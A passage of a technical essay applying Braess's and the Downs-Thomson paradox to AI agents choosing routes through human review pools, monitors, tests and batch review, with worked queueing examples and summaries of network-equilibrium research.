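|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 h | 3 h | 0 |
| 5 | 2 h 30 min | 3 h | 2 |
| 6 | 2 h 20 min | 3 h | 4 |
| 7 | 2 h 15 min | 3 h | 6 |
| 8 | 2 h 12 min | 2 h | 6 |

Raising both pools from 5 items an hour to 6 leaves the delay at three hours. As soon as a pool takes less than an hour, the shortcut becomes faster than the old routes, and agents move to it until the pool takes an hour again. All the added human capacity goes into second reviews for items that used to have only one. The company can raise both pools from 4 items an hour to 7, a 75% increase in human capacity, without changing the delay.

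Review times start to improve once every item is taking the shortcut, because no agents are left to fill the pools. At 8 items an hour, each item spends half an hour in each pool and an hour in the monitor, for a total of two hours, which is 12 minutes less than without the monitor. A monitor that does harm with small pools can therefore be worth having with large ones, and the result of a trial at one staffing level may not hold at another.

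Speeding up the long tests works much better. If the tests take s hours and the monitor takes one hour, the pools settle at s − 1 hours and the delay is 2s − 1 hours. Cutting the tests from two hours to 90 minutes cuts the delay from three hours to two. Half of the saving comes from the tests and half from the pools, which go back to taking 30 minutes because agents no longer have a reason to cross.

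### Fifteen agents that wait for clearance

So far, 6 items arrive per hour and 6 clear, with or without the monitor. With a fixed fleet, the longer delay also reduces finished work. Suppose that the company runs 15 agents, each of which submits its next item as soon as the last one clears. The backlog is then always 15 items, and by Little's law

throughput = 15 / delay

Before the monitor, the fleet finished 6 items an hour with a delay of 2.5 hours, so 6 × 2.5 = 15 items were in progress at a time. With the monitor, the delay is 3 hours and the same 15 items in progress yield only 5 finished items an hour, a sixth less. Yet the human pools are busier. Each has a load of 4, so together they carry out 8 reviews an hour to clear 5 items, compared with 6 reviews to clear 6 items before. Of the 5 items, 3 take the shortcut and each old route gets one.

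This calculation uses the delay formula for an open queue, where items arrive at the same average rate however many are already waiting. In a fleet of 15, an agent whose item is in the pool can't submit another, so arrivals slow down as the pool fills, and the true wait is a little shorter than the formula predicts. Mean value analysis, a standard method for closed networks, gives 6.15 items an hour before the monitor instead of 6. The figure after the monitor is still 5, because agents cross until the pools take an hour whatever the exact relation between load and delay. The approximation therefore slightly understates the loss, as 1 item an hour instead of 1.15.

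If agents spend time preparing each item, the proportional loss is smaller. With an hour of preparation per item, the company would need 21 agents to finish 6 items an hour without the monitor. Adding the monitor would cut output to 5.25 items an hour, a loss of one eighth.

The monitor leaves the maximum sustainable load unchanged as long as agents respond to delays, whereas the new road in Yang and Bell's example lowers it. Without the monitor, the two pools can handle just under 10 items an hour in total. They can handle the same load with it, because agents stop using the shortcut once a pool takes longer than an hour.

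The result depends on agents adjusting their routes. Suppose a third of items take the shortcut at 6 arrivals an hour, and the agents or the platform keep that share fixed as traffic grows. Each item then needs an average of one and a third human reviews, so the pools can keep up with only 7.5 items an hour. At 8 items an hour, the backlog would grow without limit, although the same pools could have handled that load easily before the monitor was added.

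### When every check is a queue

The example assumes that the two-hour tests never slow down under load, which may be unrealistic because companies also have limited numbers of test machines. *Congestion resulting from increased capacity in single-server queueing networks* (Cohen and Jeffries, 1997) drops this assumption and studies selfish routing in networks where every station is a single-server queue. It reports examples in which adding servers increases delay for all users, and others in which increasing the capacity of existing servers does the same.

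Braess's paradox needs a slow check whose delay hardly depends on load, like the two-hour test or the wide road. Single-server queues can provide one if the slow check consists of many short checks in series, each with plenty of spare capacity. One server with an average delay of two hours would be a poor fit, because it has spare capacity for only half an item an hour and its delay therefore depends very strongly on load.

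In a rebuilt version of the review example, each long test has 20 stages, and each stage has one machine that can clear 13 items an hour. At a load of 3 items an hour, a stage takes 1/(13 − 3) hours, or 6 minutes, so the whole test takes two hours. The delay without a monitor is again 2.5 hours. The added monitor has 10 stages, each of which can clear 12 items an hour, so it takes 50 minutes when there is almost no traffic.

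At the new equilibrium, about 1.7 items an hour take the shortcut and every item takes about 2 hours and 43 minutes. The slowdown is smaller than in the original example, partly because the long tests speed up when fewer items use them. Upgrading the monitor makes the slowdown worse. If each of its stages can clear 22 items an hour instead of 12, about 2.4 items an hour take the shortcut and the delay rises to 3 hours and 3 minutes. So with a single server at every station, both adding servers and speeding up existing ones can slow every item, as in Cohen and Jeffries's examples.

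### Agents that can see the queues

In the calculations so far, agents know only average delays. An AI agent might have better information, such as a dashboard showing how many items are waiting at each check. It could then take the shortcut when pool B is nearly empty and avoid it when its line is long, which ought to reduce the harm.

Calvert, Solomon and Ziedins (1997), in *Braess's paradox in a queueing network with state-dependent routing*, asked whether the paradox survives when users have this information. Their first network has two parallel routes, each with two queues in a row. Service times and the times between arrivals are exponential. Arriving customers see the queue lengths and join the route with the shortest expected time to the exit. The paper then adds a bridge between the routes, so that a customer who has finished at the first queue can cross to the second queue of the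 other route. Customers choose again at that point, using the queue lengths ahead. For some service rates, the bridge increased the expected transit time in equilibrium.

Live information doesn't remove the cause of the paradox. A customer that crosses takes into account the customers already in the line it joins, but ignores those who will arrive there later. Some of them may already be in the first queue of that route, which they chose when its second queue looked short. Calvert and colleagues' network also has no fixed delays, so every part can become congested.

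*A Paradox in a Queueing Network with State-Dependent Routing and Loss* (Ziedins, 2007) gives a related example in which speeding up an existing check makes performance worse. The network has four parallel routes with two checks each, and each check has room for at most two items, including the one under review. If the second check is full when an item passes the first, the item is lost. The penalty is 1 for turning an item away at the entrance and 2.5 for losing it between the checks. Users see the state of every route and enter only if their own expected penalty is below 1. The first check has a service rate of 1.

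Suppose an arriving user's best available route has one item at each check. If the second check has a service rate of 0.5, the chance that it will be full when the user reaches it is 4/9. The expected cost of entering is 2.5 × 4/9, or 1.11, so the user stays out. At a service rate of 1, the chance falls to 1/4 and the expected cost to 0.63, so the user enters. At this higher rate, users will even enter a route with one item at the first check and two at the second, where the expected cost is 0.94.

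Each of these decisions is right for the user who makes it, but the extra entrants take up places and cause losses among the users behind them. The users' choices match the best of the policies that Ziedins compared when the second check is slow, but not when it is fast. At high arrival rates, the total expected cost is higher with the fast check than with the slow one. These costs come from lost items, not delays, and Ziedins acknowledges that the queues are unrealistically short. She conjectures that the same thing can happen with longer queues.

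Better information can still help. *User equilibria for a parallel queueing system with state dependent routing* studies a simplified choice between private and public transport, in which expanding the private route can increase expected delay. In its examples, letting users see the state of the system weakened that effect and reduced delay considerably. This doesn't conflict with Calvert and colleagues' result, because the networks are different. A dashboard may well reduce delays in a review system, but a company can't assume that it makes every new shortcut safe.

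### Teams that share each other's reviewers

A company might have a few teams, each with a dispatcher that chooses routes for all its agents' items, rather than letting each agent choose. Each dispatcher tries to minimise its team's average delay. One might expect this to reduce the harm, since a dispatcher takes account of the delays its items cause each other.

Kameda describes a simple system in which a few dispatchers do worse than selfish individuals would. Two teams have identical review pools. Each pool clears μ items an hour and receives φ items an hour from its own team. At first each team can use only its own pool, so the delay is 1/(μ − φ). Then a new connection lets each dispatcher send items to the other team's pool, and each transfer takes t hours.

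With μ = 10, φ = 8 and a transfer time of one hour, the delay before the connection is added is 30 minutes. An agent choosing for its own item would never use the connection, because the item would spend an hour reaching a pool no faster than the one it left. But a dispatcher minimizing its team's total delay would send the item away. Keeping one more item at home adds two and a half hours to that total, with 30 minutes for the item itself and two hours spread over the team's other items. Sending it away adds only an hour and a half, because the two hours of added delay fall on the other team.

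The other dispatcher does the same. In equilibrium, each team sends 2 of its 8 items an hour to the other's pool. Both pools still have a load of 8, so neither is faster, but a quarter of all items now spend an hour in transfer. Each team's average delay therefore rises from 30 minutes to 45.

For given values of μ and φ, the worst transfer time multiplies the delay by 1 + φ/(8(μ − φ)), which grows without limit as the pools approach full utilisation. In Kameda's results for networks like Cohen and Kelly's, this factor never exceeds two. The extreme cases seem unrealistic, though. With 9.5 arrivals an hour at each pool, the worst case raises the delay from 2 hours to 6.75, but each dispatcher would have to send a quarter of its items on a 19-hour transfer.

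## Which layouts and loads allow the paradox

The two-pool review network has the same layout as Braess's roads. Two routes run from start to finish, and a link lets traffic leave one route halfway and join the other. Milchtaich proved in *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* (2006) that the paradox can't occur without this layout if all users are alike and share one start and one end. In a network that contains this layout, the paradox can occur, but only for some combinations of delays and loads.

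### Series, parallel and crossing links

Milchtaich's immune networks are "series-parallel", meaning they can be built from single checks by repeatedly joining two pieces, either in series, so that every item goes through both, or in parallel, so that each item goes through one or the other. For example, a monitor followed by a choice of two human pools and then a final sign-off is series-parallel.

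The vulnerable layout is called the Wheatstone network. It has a start, a finish, and two points between them, P and Q. Each point has one link from the start and one to the finish, and a fifth link joins P to Q. In the review example, items reach P when they leave pool A and Q when they join the line for pool B, and the monitor is the fifth link. Without the monitor, only two parallel routes remain.

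A Wheatstone network can be hard to spot in a large diagram, but Milchtaich's definition provides a test. The diagram contains one if, ignoring one-way arrows, two routes cross the same link in opposite directions. The link between P and Q meets this condition, because one route goes from the start through P and Q to the finish and another goes through Q and then P. Making the monitor one-way doesn't change this, because Milchtaich's model treats a one-way link as a two-way link with a prohibitive delay in one direction.

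The theorem assumes that a route's delay is the sum of the delays at its checks and that no check gets faster as its load grows. The proof uses the fact that when engineers speed up a check in a series-parallel network and agents change routes, with total traffic unchanged, at least one route made up of checks already in use always has no check that has become busier. That route is no slower than before, and at the new equilibrium no agent takes a slower one. In the two-pool network, no such route exists after the company adds the monitor, because every route includes at least one pool and the load on both pools has risen from 3 items an hour to 4.

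A series-parallel network can still be slower than it needs to be. In Milchtaich's example, visitors to a seaside town choose between two beaches on Saturday and again on Sunday, which translates into two rounds of review. In each round, an agent can use an internal pool, which takes 2x hours, or an outside pool, which takes 2 + x hours, where x is the fraction of agents using that pool. The internal pool is never slower than the outside one, so all agents use it in both rounds and wait four hours in total. If half of them used the outside pool in the first round and the other half used it in the second, everyone would wait three and a half hours.

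This matters when agents have different permissions. Suppose the company enforces the better arrangement by barring half of its agents from the internal pool in the first round and the other half in the second. If it later lifts both restrictions, every agent's delay rises from 3.5 hours to 4, although no pool has lost capacity. Milchtaich proves that when users can differ in this way, a network is immune to the paradox only if each route has a link that no other route uses. Parallel pools meet that condition, but two rounds with a choice of pool in each don't.

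### Any two approvers from a list

Many companies require a set number of approvals in any order, for example from any two of five senior engineers. Such rules are awkward to draw as a road network, so Milchtaich's theorem doesn't suit them well. In *Matroids are Immune to Braess Paradox*, Fujishige, Goemans and colleagues (2015) instead describe each user's options as sets of resources, and ask which collections of sets rule out the paradox whatever the delays are.

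The answer is collections with an exchange property, which mathematicians call the bases of a matroid. A collection has this property if, for any two acceptable sets of reviewers that each have no one to spare, anyone who is only in the first set can be replaced with someone who is only in the second, and the first set is still acceptable. "Any k reviewers from one list" has the property, because every swap leaves k reviewers from the list. The two-pool network lacks it, because an old route has two checks and the shortcut has three, and one-for-one swaps can't change the number of checks.

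Under the any-k rule, adding or speeding up a reviewer can't lengthen any reviewer's delay. Suppose it did lengthen the delay of one reviewer, Erin. Her load must have grown, and since the total number of reviews hasn't changed, some other reviewer, Frank, must have a smaller load. Before the change, Frank's delay was no longer than Erin's, or agents would have moved work from him to her. After the change, Erin's delay is no longer than Frank's, for the same reason. Frank's delay hasn't grown, because his load fell. So Erin's new delay is at most Frank's new delay, which is at most Frank's old delay, which is at most Erin's old delay, contradicting the assumption that her delay grew.

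Adding reviewers to the list therefore can't increase delay. For example, 6 items arrive per hour, and each needs two approvals, one after the other, from three reviewers who can each clear 5 items an hour. Each reviewer receives 4 items an hour, so an approval takes one hour and an item takes two. Adding a fourth reviewer of the same speed cuts the total time per item to one hour. If the fourth can clear only 2 items an hour, agents send her 0.75 items an hour and the total falls to 1 hour and 36 minutes. If she can clear only one, agents don't use her and the total stays at two hours.

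The proof depends on agents choosing their own reviewers. If a dispatcher instead split the 12 reviews per hour evenly among the four reviewers, the slowest would get 3 an hour, and her queue would grow without limit.

Fujishige and colleagues also assume that each player controls a negligible share of the traffic, so their theorem doesn't apply to team dispatchers like the two in Kameda's example, each of which controlled half. The theorem requires that each reviewer's delay depend only on that reviewer's own load and never fall as the load rises. The single-server formula 1/(μ − λ) satisfies this, but batch review may not, because a batch fills sooner when more items arrive. The theorem also requires that an agent's total delay be the sum of the delays at its reviewers. This is true if approvals happen one after another, but the theorem doesn't cover an agent that requests both approvals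 at once, because it waits only for the slower of the two.

The theorem does allow teams to have different lists and need different numbers of approvals. It also allows a rule that requires one approval from each of several roles, such as security and legal, where some people can fill either role but not both for the same item. Fujishige and colleagues give an equivalent example in which customers need data centres in several areas and can't use the same centre twice.

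A drop in one team's traffic can't lengthen anyone's delay either, though in some networks it can. In a road example from the same paper, when one group of drivers stops travelling, another changes its route and delays a third. If the third group has 10 units of traffic, total travel cost rises from 6 to 12.

These results assume that each team's list of existing reviewers stays the same. Hiring someone new is safe, but letting a team use reviewers who previously served only other teams may not be, as in the example with two rounds and internal and outside pools.

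### Common review arrangements

The table applies the two theorems to common arrangements, assuming many small agents that choose their own routes where the policy lets them.

| Arrangement | Layout | Can Braess's paradox occur? |
|---|---|---|
| One pool with one queue | Single link | No, because agents have no route to choose |
| Parallel specialist pools, one review per item | Parallel links | No, even if some items qualify for several pools |
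| Any two of n approvers, in turn | Sets with the exchange property | No |
| Monitor, then a human for escalated items | Series | No, if the monitor escalates the same items as before |
| Two rounds with a choice of pool in each | Parallel pairs in series | Not if all agents have the same permissions, but widening unequal permissions can slow everyone |
| Two sequences with a crossing option | Wheatstone | Yes, at some loads |

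If the answer here is no, that rules out only Braess's paradox. The slow reviewer still causes delays in a single shared queue, and Graham's list anomaly can still delay a job whose parts depend on one another.

The table also assumes that the layout stays the same while capacity changes. If a company with two separate sequences lets items switch freely at the halfway point, it adds a crossing link, even though the resulting layout of two rounds with a choice in each looks safe. In the example with 4,000 drivers, adding such a link lengthened every trip from 65 minutes to 80.

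Nagurney and Nagurney cite a 1984 proof that an added route cannot cause the paradox if it shares no links with any other route. *Avoiding the Braess paradox in non-cooperative networks* (1999) shows that upgrades to computer networks avoid the paradox when they add capacity across the whole network or concentrate on direct connections.

### The harmful range of loads

The vulnerable layout produces the paradox only at certain loads. The next table shows the two-pool network at different loads. Each pool can clear 5 items an hour, tests take two hours, and the monitor takes one hour.

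| Items arriving per hour | Delay without the monitor | Delay with the monitor | Items taking the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 30 min | all |
| 3 | 2 h 17 min | 2 h | all |
| 4 | 2 h 20 min | 3 h | all |
| 6 | 2 h 30 min | 3 h | a third |
| 7 | 2 h 40 min | 3 h | a seventh |
| 8 | 3 h | 3 h | none |
| 9 | 4 h | 4 h | none |

At light loads, the pools have so much spare capacity that a second human review adds little delay, and the monitor saves time. The delays with and without the monitor are equal at about 3.5 items an hour. Above that, the monitor adds delay, with a peak of 40 minutes at 4 items an hour. This stops when the load reaches 8 items an hour, because a pool then takes an hour even without crossing traffic and the shortcut no longer saves anyone time.

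A company that tests the monitor at 3 items an hour will therefore find that it works, but the same monitor will slow every item if traffic rises to 4 items an hour.

Braess's original network behaves the same way. Pas and Principio (1997), in *Braess' paradox: Some new insights*, showed that the paradox occurs in this network only within an intermediate range of demand, which Nagurney and Nagurney give as 2.58 to 8.89 vehicles per unit of time. All drivers use the new link up to a demand of about 3.64, and none use it above 8.89. The delay formulas imply that the link raises travel time by at most 23%, at a demand of 3.64, and by 11% at Braess's own demand of 6.

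Some networks with a crossing link have no harmful range. In *Hierarchical Traffic Networks*, Moreira and Zverovich (2026) give the conditions for one when delays rise linearly with load. If the two old routes mirror each other, a harmful range exists only if delay rises faster with load on the narrow roads than on the wide ones, and the link plus a narrow road is quicker than a wide road when the roads are empty.

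Similar reasoning applies to the review network, although a queue's delay doesn't follow a straight line. An empty pool takes 12 minutes, so someone uses the shortcut at light loads whenever the monitor takes less than 108 minutes. A 90-minute monitor does harm between about 2.4 and 6 arrivals an hour, adding 13 minutes at 3 an hour, but is harmless at 6. An instant monitor does harm between about 4.1 and 9 arrivals an hour. Making a monitor faster moves the harmful range to higher loads.

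When the number of agents is fixed, the range in which the paradox occurs depends on that number instead of the arrival rate. *Exploring the Braess Paradox* (Lassarre, Schadschneider and Tordeux, 2025) studies a road network in which a constant number of vehicles return to the start after each trip. Each highway takes a fixed time T, each city road takes ω times the number of vehicles on it, and the shortcut between the city roads takes no time. The paradox occurs when the number of vehicles is between T/ω and 4T/ω. It is worst at 2T/ω, where the shortcut doubles the travel time.

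In review terms, T is the two-hour test and ω is the 12 minutes a pool needs per item, so an instant monitor would do harm with between 10 and 40 agents. With 20 agents, the delay would rise from two hours to four and finished work would fall from 10 items an hour to 5. These formulas leave out waits caused by random variation, which matter more in small fleets. Lassarre and colleagues' simulations with random travel times matched the formulas on average, but their T/ω was equivalent to 100 vehicles, compared with 10 in this example.

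### Does high load really remove the paradox?

Anna Nagurney proved in *The negation of the Braess paradox as demand increases* (2010) that the paradox disappears at high enough demand, because drivers stop using the new route. Her proof, like the table for the two-pool network, compares steady equilibria. Other models of how drivers behave and how queues build up give a different answer.

*Investigating Braess' Paradox with Time-Dependent Queues* models the original five-link network with queues that build up over time, and finds that the paradox still occurs at high demand. Lassarre and colleagues also simulated drivers who choose a route at the start of each trip based on current road conditions. Choosing this way weakened the paradox at moderate loads but worsened it at high loads, where drivers kept taking the shortcut even though nobody uses it in the steady equilibrium. Letting drivers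 choose again halfway brought travel times close to those in the steady equilibrium.

So a company with a backlog is safer checking how many items go through a harmful shortcut than assuming its agents have stopped using it.

### Links that lower the capacity of the network

A new link can also reduce the amount of traffic a network can carry. *A capacity paradox in network design and how to avoid it* (Yang and Bell, 1998) demonstrates this with a small road network in which each road has an explicit limit. Adding the link lowers the largest demand that the network can accommodate at equilibrium.

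The two-pool network has the same problem if its pools have a limit below their service rate. Suppose the reviewers have other duties, so the company allows each pool at most 3.5 reviews an hour. Without the monitor, the pools share the traffic equally and the network can carry 7 items an hour. With the monitor, every item goes through both pools at light loads, so each pool reaches its limit when only 3.5 items arrive per hour, which halves the network's capacity.

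Without such a limit, as in the earlier example, agents stop using the shortcut before the pools are full. The limit of 3.5 takes effect while the pools are still fast and agents have no reason to stop using the shortcut.

Yang and Bell's remedy is to plan for reserve capacity, which is how far existing demand could grow before some road reached its limit. At 3 items an hour, the monitor cuts the delay by 17 minutes but also reduces reserve capacity. Traffic could more than double without the monitor, but can grow by only a sixth with it.

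*The Braess Paradox in Dynamic Traffic* (2022) simulated individual vehicles on a small grid to test whether adding a path lowers the flow out of the network. The path never increased that flow and reduced it by as much as 7.4%. But when vehicles could enter at several points, the path barely changed the network's capacity. A large loss of capacity is possible in principle but didn't appear in that grid.

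### How severe and how common the paradox is

If delays rise in a straight line with load, the paradox can lengthen the average journey by at most a third. Milchtaich cites Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos for the underlying result that, with such delays, selfish routing takes at most 4/3 as long on average as the best possible routing. Adding a link cannot make the best possible average worse than the old equilibrium, so the new equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the old one. Fujishige and colleagues' introductory example reaches this limit, as travel time rises from 1.5 to 2.

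Queueing delay doesn't rise in a straight line with load, and for delay functions in general, the ratio of delay under selfish routing to delay under the best routing has no upper limit. The layout still limits how much an added link can increase delays. Kameda showed that it can't double them in networks like Cohen and Kelly's. In larger networks, the increase can be larger. Milchtaich reports Roughgarden's finding that the greatest possible improvement from removing links rises with the number of junctions. Lin, Roughgarden and Tardos found that it also rises with the number of links removed.

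Estimates of how often the paradox occurs differ widely because researchers have asked different questions. Steinberg and Zangwill concluded in *The Prevalence of Braess' Paradox* (1983) that, under their assumptions, a new route is about as likely to cause the paradox as not. Valiant and Roughgarden studied large random networks in 2006 and found, in Moreira and Zverovich's summary, that there is almost certainly some level of demand at which removing a suitable set of links would shorten journeys by a constant factor. Because the researcher can choose both the demand and the links, this result doesn't show that the paradox is nearly universal.

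Moreira and Zverovich kept Braess's five-link layout and drew its roads' properties at random. Each road had a rank, such as motorway or local road, which determined its travel time when empty and how quickly it became congested. In their main comparison, fewer than 1% of the sampled networks could have the paradox at any level of demand, and the highest figure in their other experiments was about 3%. They warn that these figures aren't estimates for real roads.

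None of these figures apply to review systems, because companies don't design such systems at random. A company that adds a quick monitor to bypass slow tests is deliberately building the kind of shortcut that can cause the paradox. A particular system's layout and measured delays are better evidence than any general rate.

### When the platform minimises total delay

A platform that minimises total delay, rather than each item's own delay, can leave a new option unused, as a central controller of road traffic can. Adding an option therefore can't raise the minimum total delay, whatever the layout or load. Speeding up a check can't raise it either, because the old assignment would take no longer than before.

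Tolls can lead selfish users to the same assignment. Nagurney and Nagurney describe tolls that charge each driver for the delay they impose on everyone else. In the two-pool network with 3 items an hour at each pool, the toll would be 45 minutes per pool. With tolls included, an agent would count 3 hours and 15 minutes for an old route and 3 hours and 30 minutes for the shortcut, so it wouldn't take the shortcut.

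Some items can take longer even when the total time falls. In the best assignment for the 4,000 drivers, the 500 who use the free link take 45 minutes, but the other 3,500 take 67.5, up from 65 without the link.

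## Direct review against batch review: when added reviewers make both slower

Parallel routes are immune to Braess's paradox only if no route gets faster as its load grows. Batch review breaks that condition because reviewers start only when a set number of items has collected, and a batch fills sooner when more items join. If agents can choose between batch review and an ordinary queue, adding reviewers to the ordinary queue can slow both routes, even with no shortcut between them.

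This is the Downs-Thomson paradox, which Anthony Downs (1962) and J. M. Thomson (1977) described for roads and public transport. When a city widens a road, some train passengers start to drive. The railway then earns less from fares, so it runs fewer trains, and the longer waits lead more people to drive. This can continue until the road is slower than it was before the widening.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics counts this as a type of Braess's paradox under its broad definition. Here the delay on one link falls as traffic rises, whereas in Braess's original paradox the delay on every link rises.

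### Ten items an hour

Suppose that 10 items arrive per hour, and each agent chooses between two kinds of review:

- Direct review is a single queue that can clear 6 items an hour. Its delay is 1/(6 − load) hours.
- Batch review waits until six items have collected and then takes half an hour. A reviewer is always free to start a full batch.

The first item in a batch waits for five more to arrive, and the last doesn't wait at all. An item waits for 2.5 arrivals on average, which takes 2.5/b hours if b items an hour join the batches.

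At equilibrium, 5 items an hour take each route. Direct review takes 1/(6 − 5) hours, or 60 minutes. Batch review also takes 60 minutes, because an item waits an average of 30 minutes for its batch to fill and then 30 minutes for the review.

The company then raises direct capacity from 6 items an hour to 7. If no agents changed routes, direct review would now take 30 minutes. But agents start to switch from batch review. Once direct review receives 6 items an hour, it takes 60 minutes again, while batch review, with only 4, takes 67.5. Direct review is still faster, so more agents switch, until both routes take about 69 minutes.

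| Direct capacity per hour | Items choosing direct review | Items choosing batches | Time by the routes in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 45 min |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 60 min |
| 7 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 69 min |
| 8 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 86 min |
| 9 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 133 min |
| 11 | 10 | 0 | 60 min |
| 12 | 10 | 0 | 30 min |

A company that hired one direct reviewer at a time would see delays get worse with each hire, with the biggest increases just before the problem disappears. It would have to go from 6 direct reviewers to 11 to get back to its original delay, and it would need a capacity of about 11.3 to match the 45 minutes that items would take with no direct review.

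Both routes keep up with their arrivals at capacities of 6 to 9, so throughput stays at 10 items an hour. But by Little's law, the backlog grows from 10 items to 22.

An agent that chooses direct review delays the others because it lengthens the direct queue and makes batches fill more slowly. At the 60-minute equilibrium, moving one item from direct review to a batch would not change how long that item takes, but it would save the other items a total of about five and a half hours, five in the direct queue and half an hour in the batches.

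If the company instead keeps the original direct pool and opens a second one with its own queue and a capacity of 3 items an hour, all three routes settle at 97 minutes. That is better than the 133 minutes with a single pool handling 9 items an hour, but still much worse than the original 60.

### A direct capacity of exactly ten

The table leaves out a capacity of 10 because the system then has no equilibrium with a finite delay. If b items an hour go to batch review, direct review has spare capacity for b items an hour and takes 1/b hours, while batch review takes 2.5/b + 0.5 hours. Direct review is therefore faster for any split, so agents keep moving to it. Once they have all moved, direct review receives 10 items an hour, its full capacity, and its queue grows without limit.

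Nor can an agent escape by going back to the batches, since it would have to wait for five others to do the same.

Capacities close to 10 are almost as bad, with a delay of nearly 16 hours at 9.9 and 10 hours at 10.1. Unlike in Cohen and Kelly's network, the increase has no upper limit, because the time a batch takes to fill grows without limit as its traffic approaches zero.

### Queueing models of the paradox

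*The Downs-Thomson Effect in a Markov Process* (Calvert, 1997) shows that faster service can lengthen the average journey through two parallel queues. Customers in the model choose the quickest journey given the current state of the queues, so the effect doesn't depend on their being poorly informed.

The review example follows the version of Calvert's model in Ziedins's lecture slides, *Self-optimising state-dependent routing in parallel queues*. One queue has a single server and represents the road. The other serves customers in batches, like a shuttle bus that leaves when full, and always has a bus ready. Some customers always take the bus, and the others choose a route. In her main example, these two groups arrive at rates of 0.1 and 1 per unit of time, and each batch holds three customers. Her formulas give an equilibrium time of 2.4 when the road's service rate is 0.8, rising to 3.1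 at 0.95 and 5 at 1.05.

The committed customers limit the damage because they keep the buses filling even when everyone else drives, so the average bus journey in this example can't exceed 11. A review system gets similar protection if some items always have to go through batch review. With one such item an hour on top of the original 10, the average wait for a batch of six to fill would never exceed two and a half hours.

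#### More than one equilibrium

With batches of six, the review example has only one equilibrium at every capacity except 10. Smaller batches can give several equilibria, as Afimeimounga's *The User Optimal Policy for a Simple Markov Transportation Network* shows for Calvert's type of network when users know only the average delays.

For example, suppose batches hold two items instead of six and direct capacity is 10.1. If everyone uses direct review, the delay is 10 hours, and no agent gains by waiting alone for a partner. But if 0.77 items an hour use the batches, both routes take 69 minutes, and no agent gains by switching there either. Both outcomes are stable, meaning agents reverse any small shift away from them. A third equilibrium, with 0.13 items an hour in the batches, is unstable. If slightly more agents join the batches, batch review becomes the faster route and attracts others,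 while if slightly fewer join, the remaining agents switch to direct review.

So two companies with the same staff and the same workload could have very different delays, depending on how their agents started out.

The problem is worse when both routes use batches. Chen, Holmes and Ziedins (2011) studied two such routes side by side in *Monotonicity properties of user equilibrium policies for parallel batch systems*. In one of their examples, converted to hours, both teams review in batches of five. Each hour, three items always go to the first team, one always goes to the second, and four more can go to either. The second team takes half an hour per batch.

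Suppose the first team needs only 15 minutes for a review. If the agents send all 4 items there, the items take about 32 minutes. If they send them all to the second team, the items take 54 minutes, but an agent that switched alone would have its item take 55, because the first team's batches fill slowly. The agents can therefore stay with the slower team indefinitely, even after the first team cuts its review time from two hours to 15 minutes.

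#### Agents that can see the batches

If five items are waiting, the next one completes the batch and is finished in half an hour, on average. An agent that can see this will often choose the batch even if direct review usually takes less time. This keeps some traffic in the batches and makes the paradox milder.

In Chen and colleagues' model, agents with this information always have exactly one equilibrium policy. In their numerical example, the average delay is usually lower than when agents know only the averages, though it is higher for some service rates. The paradox still occurs. As one team gets faster, the average delay mostly falls, but it jumps up whenever the improvement changes agents' choice of batch in some situation.

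### Paid fast tracks

A route can also get better with use because its users share its costs. *On the Downs–Thomson Paradox in a Self-Financing Two-Tier Queuing System* (Guo, Lindsey and Zhang, 2014) models a free queue beside a paid one, each with a single server. A planner chooses the paid queue's capacity and price to maximise welfare, but the revenue has to cover the cost. If customers use both queues, raising the free queue's capacity makes that queue slower and lowers welfare.

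A company could create this situation by offering a free review pool and a fast track that it funds by charging teams per item. Suppose the company promises an average delay of 15 minutes on the fast track. Under the single-server formula, the track needs spare capacity for 4 items an hour, however many it receives. If it receives 8 items an hour, the company must pay for capacity to review 12, or 1.5 times the number received. If volume falls to 4 items an hour, the company must pay for capacity to review 8, or twice the number received, so the fee per item rises by a third.

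If the company now adds free reviewers, some teams leave the fast track, and the fee rises for the rest. The higher fee makes more teams leave, and the free queue grows until its delay is long enough to make the fee worth paying. This simple version keeps the fast track's delay fixed, whereas the planner in the model can change it. Both versions depend on the paid queue costing less per item as it grows, and on a rule that its fees must cover its costs.

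The pricing rule also matters in *A bottleneck model with shared autonomous vehicles* (Satsukawa and Takayama, 2025), a transport model in which commuters choose between their own cars and a shared driverless service on the same congested road. The service has a large fixed cost, and its vehicles take up less road capacity than private cars. If the fare equals the average cost per passenger, widening the road can raise everyone's commuting cost. If the fare covers only the extra cost of each passenger, or if a monopoly sets it to maximise profit, widening the road always lowers commuting costs.

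If the company charged teams only the extra cost of reviewing each item on a fast track, the fee would not rise as teams left. The company would have to pay the fixed costs from another budget, since the operator in Satsukawa and Takayama's model makes a loss under that rule.

### Batches with a timer

The worst delays in the review example come from batches that rarely fill. A company would probably notice an item waiting all day for five others, and the usual remedy is a timer. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes one for code changes that have passed their checks. An administrator can set a minimum number of changes to merge together and a wait time after which a smaller group can be merged.

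*Inbound Replenishment and Outbound Dispatch Decisions under Hybrid Shipment Consolidation Policies* (Wei, Çetinkaya and Cline, 2020) studies the same choice for warehouses that combine orders into shipments. Its measure of average wait, the expected total wait per batch divided by the expected number of items per batch, also works for review.

Suppose a batch closes when it has six items or when its first item has waited an hour, whichever comes first. Write qⱼ for the chance that at least j more items arrive within that hour. The batch then spends an average of qⱼ/b hours with exactly j items waiting, so

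mean wait = (q₁ + 2q₂ + 3q₃ + 4q₄ + 5q₅) / (b × (1 + q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅))

Without a timer, every qⱼ is 1 and the formula gives 15/(6b), which equals the earlier 2.5/b. With the timer and 4 items an hour, the five chances are about 0.98, 0.91, 0.76, 0.57 and 0.37. The total wait per batch is 9.2/4 = 2.3 hours and the average batch has 4.6 items, so the mean wait is 30 minutes, compared with 37.5 without the timer.

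That is almost exactly the equilibrium for a direct capacity of 7. Batch review takes 30 + 30 = 60 minutes. Direct review handles the other 6 items and takes 1/(7 − 6) hours, which is also 60 minutes. The next table gives the results for other capacities, and the average delay if a platform assigns items to minimise the total delay.

| Direct capacity per hour | Agents choose, no timer | Agents choose, one-hour timer | Platform assigns, no timer |
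|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 min | 56 min | 42 min |
| 7 | 69 min | 60 min | 40 min |
| 8 | 86 min | 65 min | 39 min |
| 9 | 133 min | 70 min | 37 min |
| 10 | no limit | 77 min | 36 min |
| 11 | 60 min | 60 min | 34 min |
| 12 | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |

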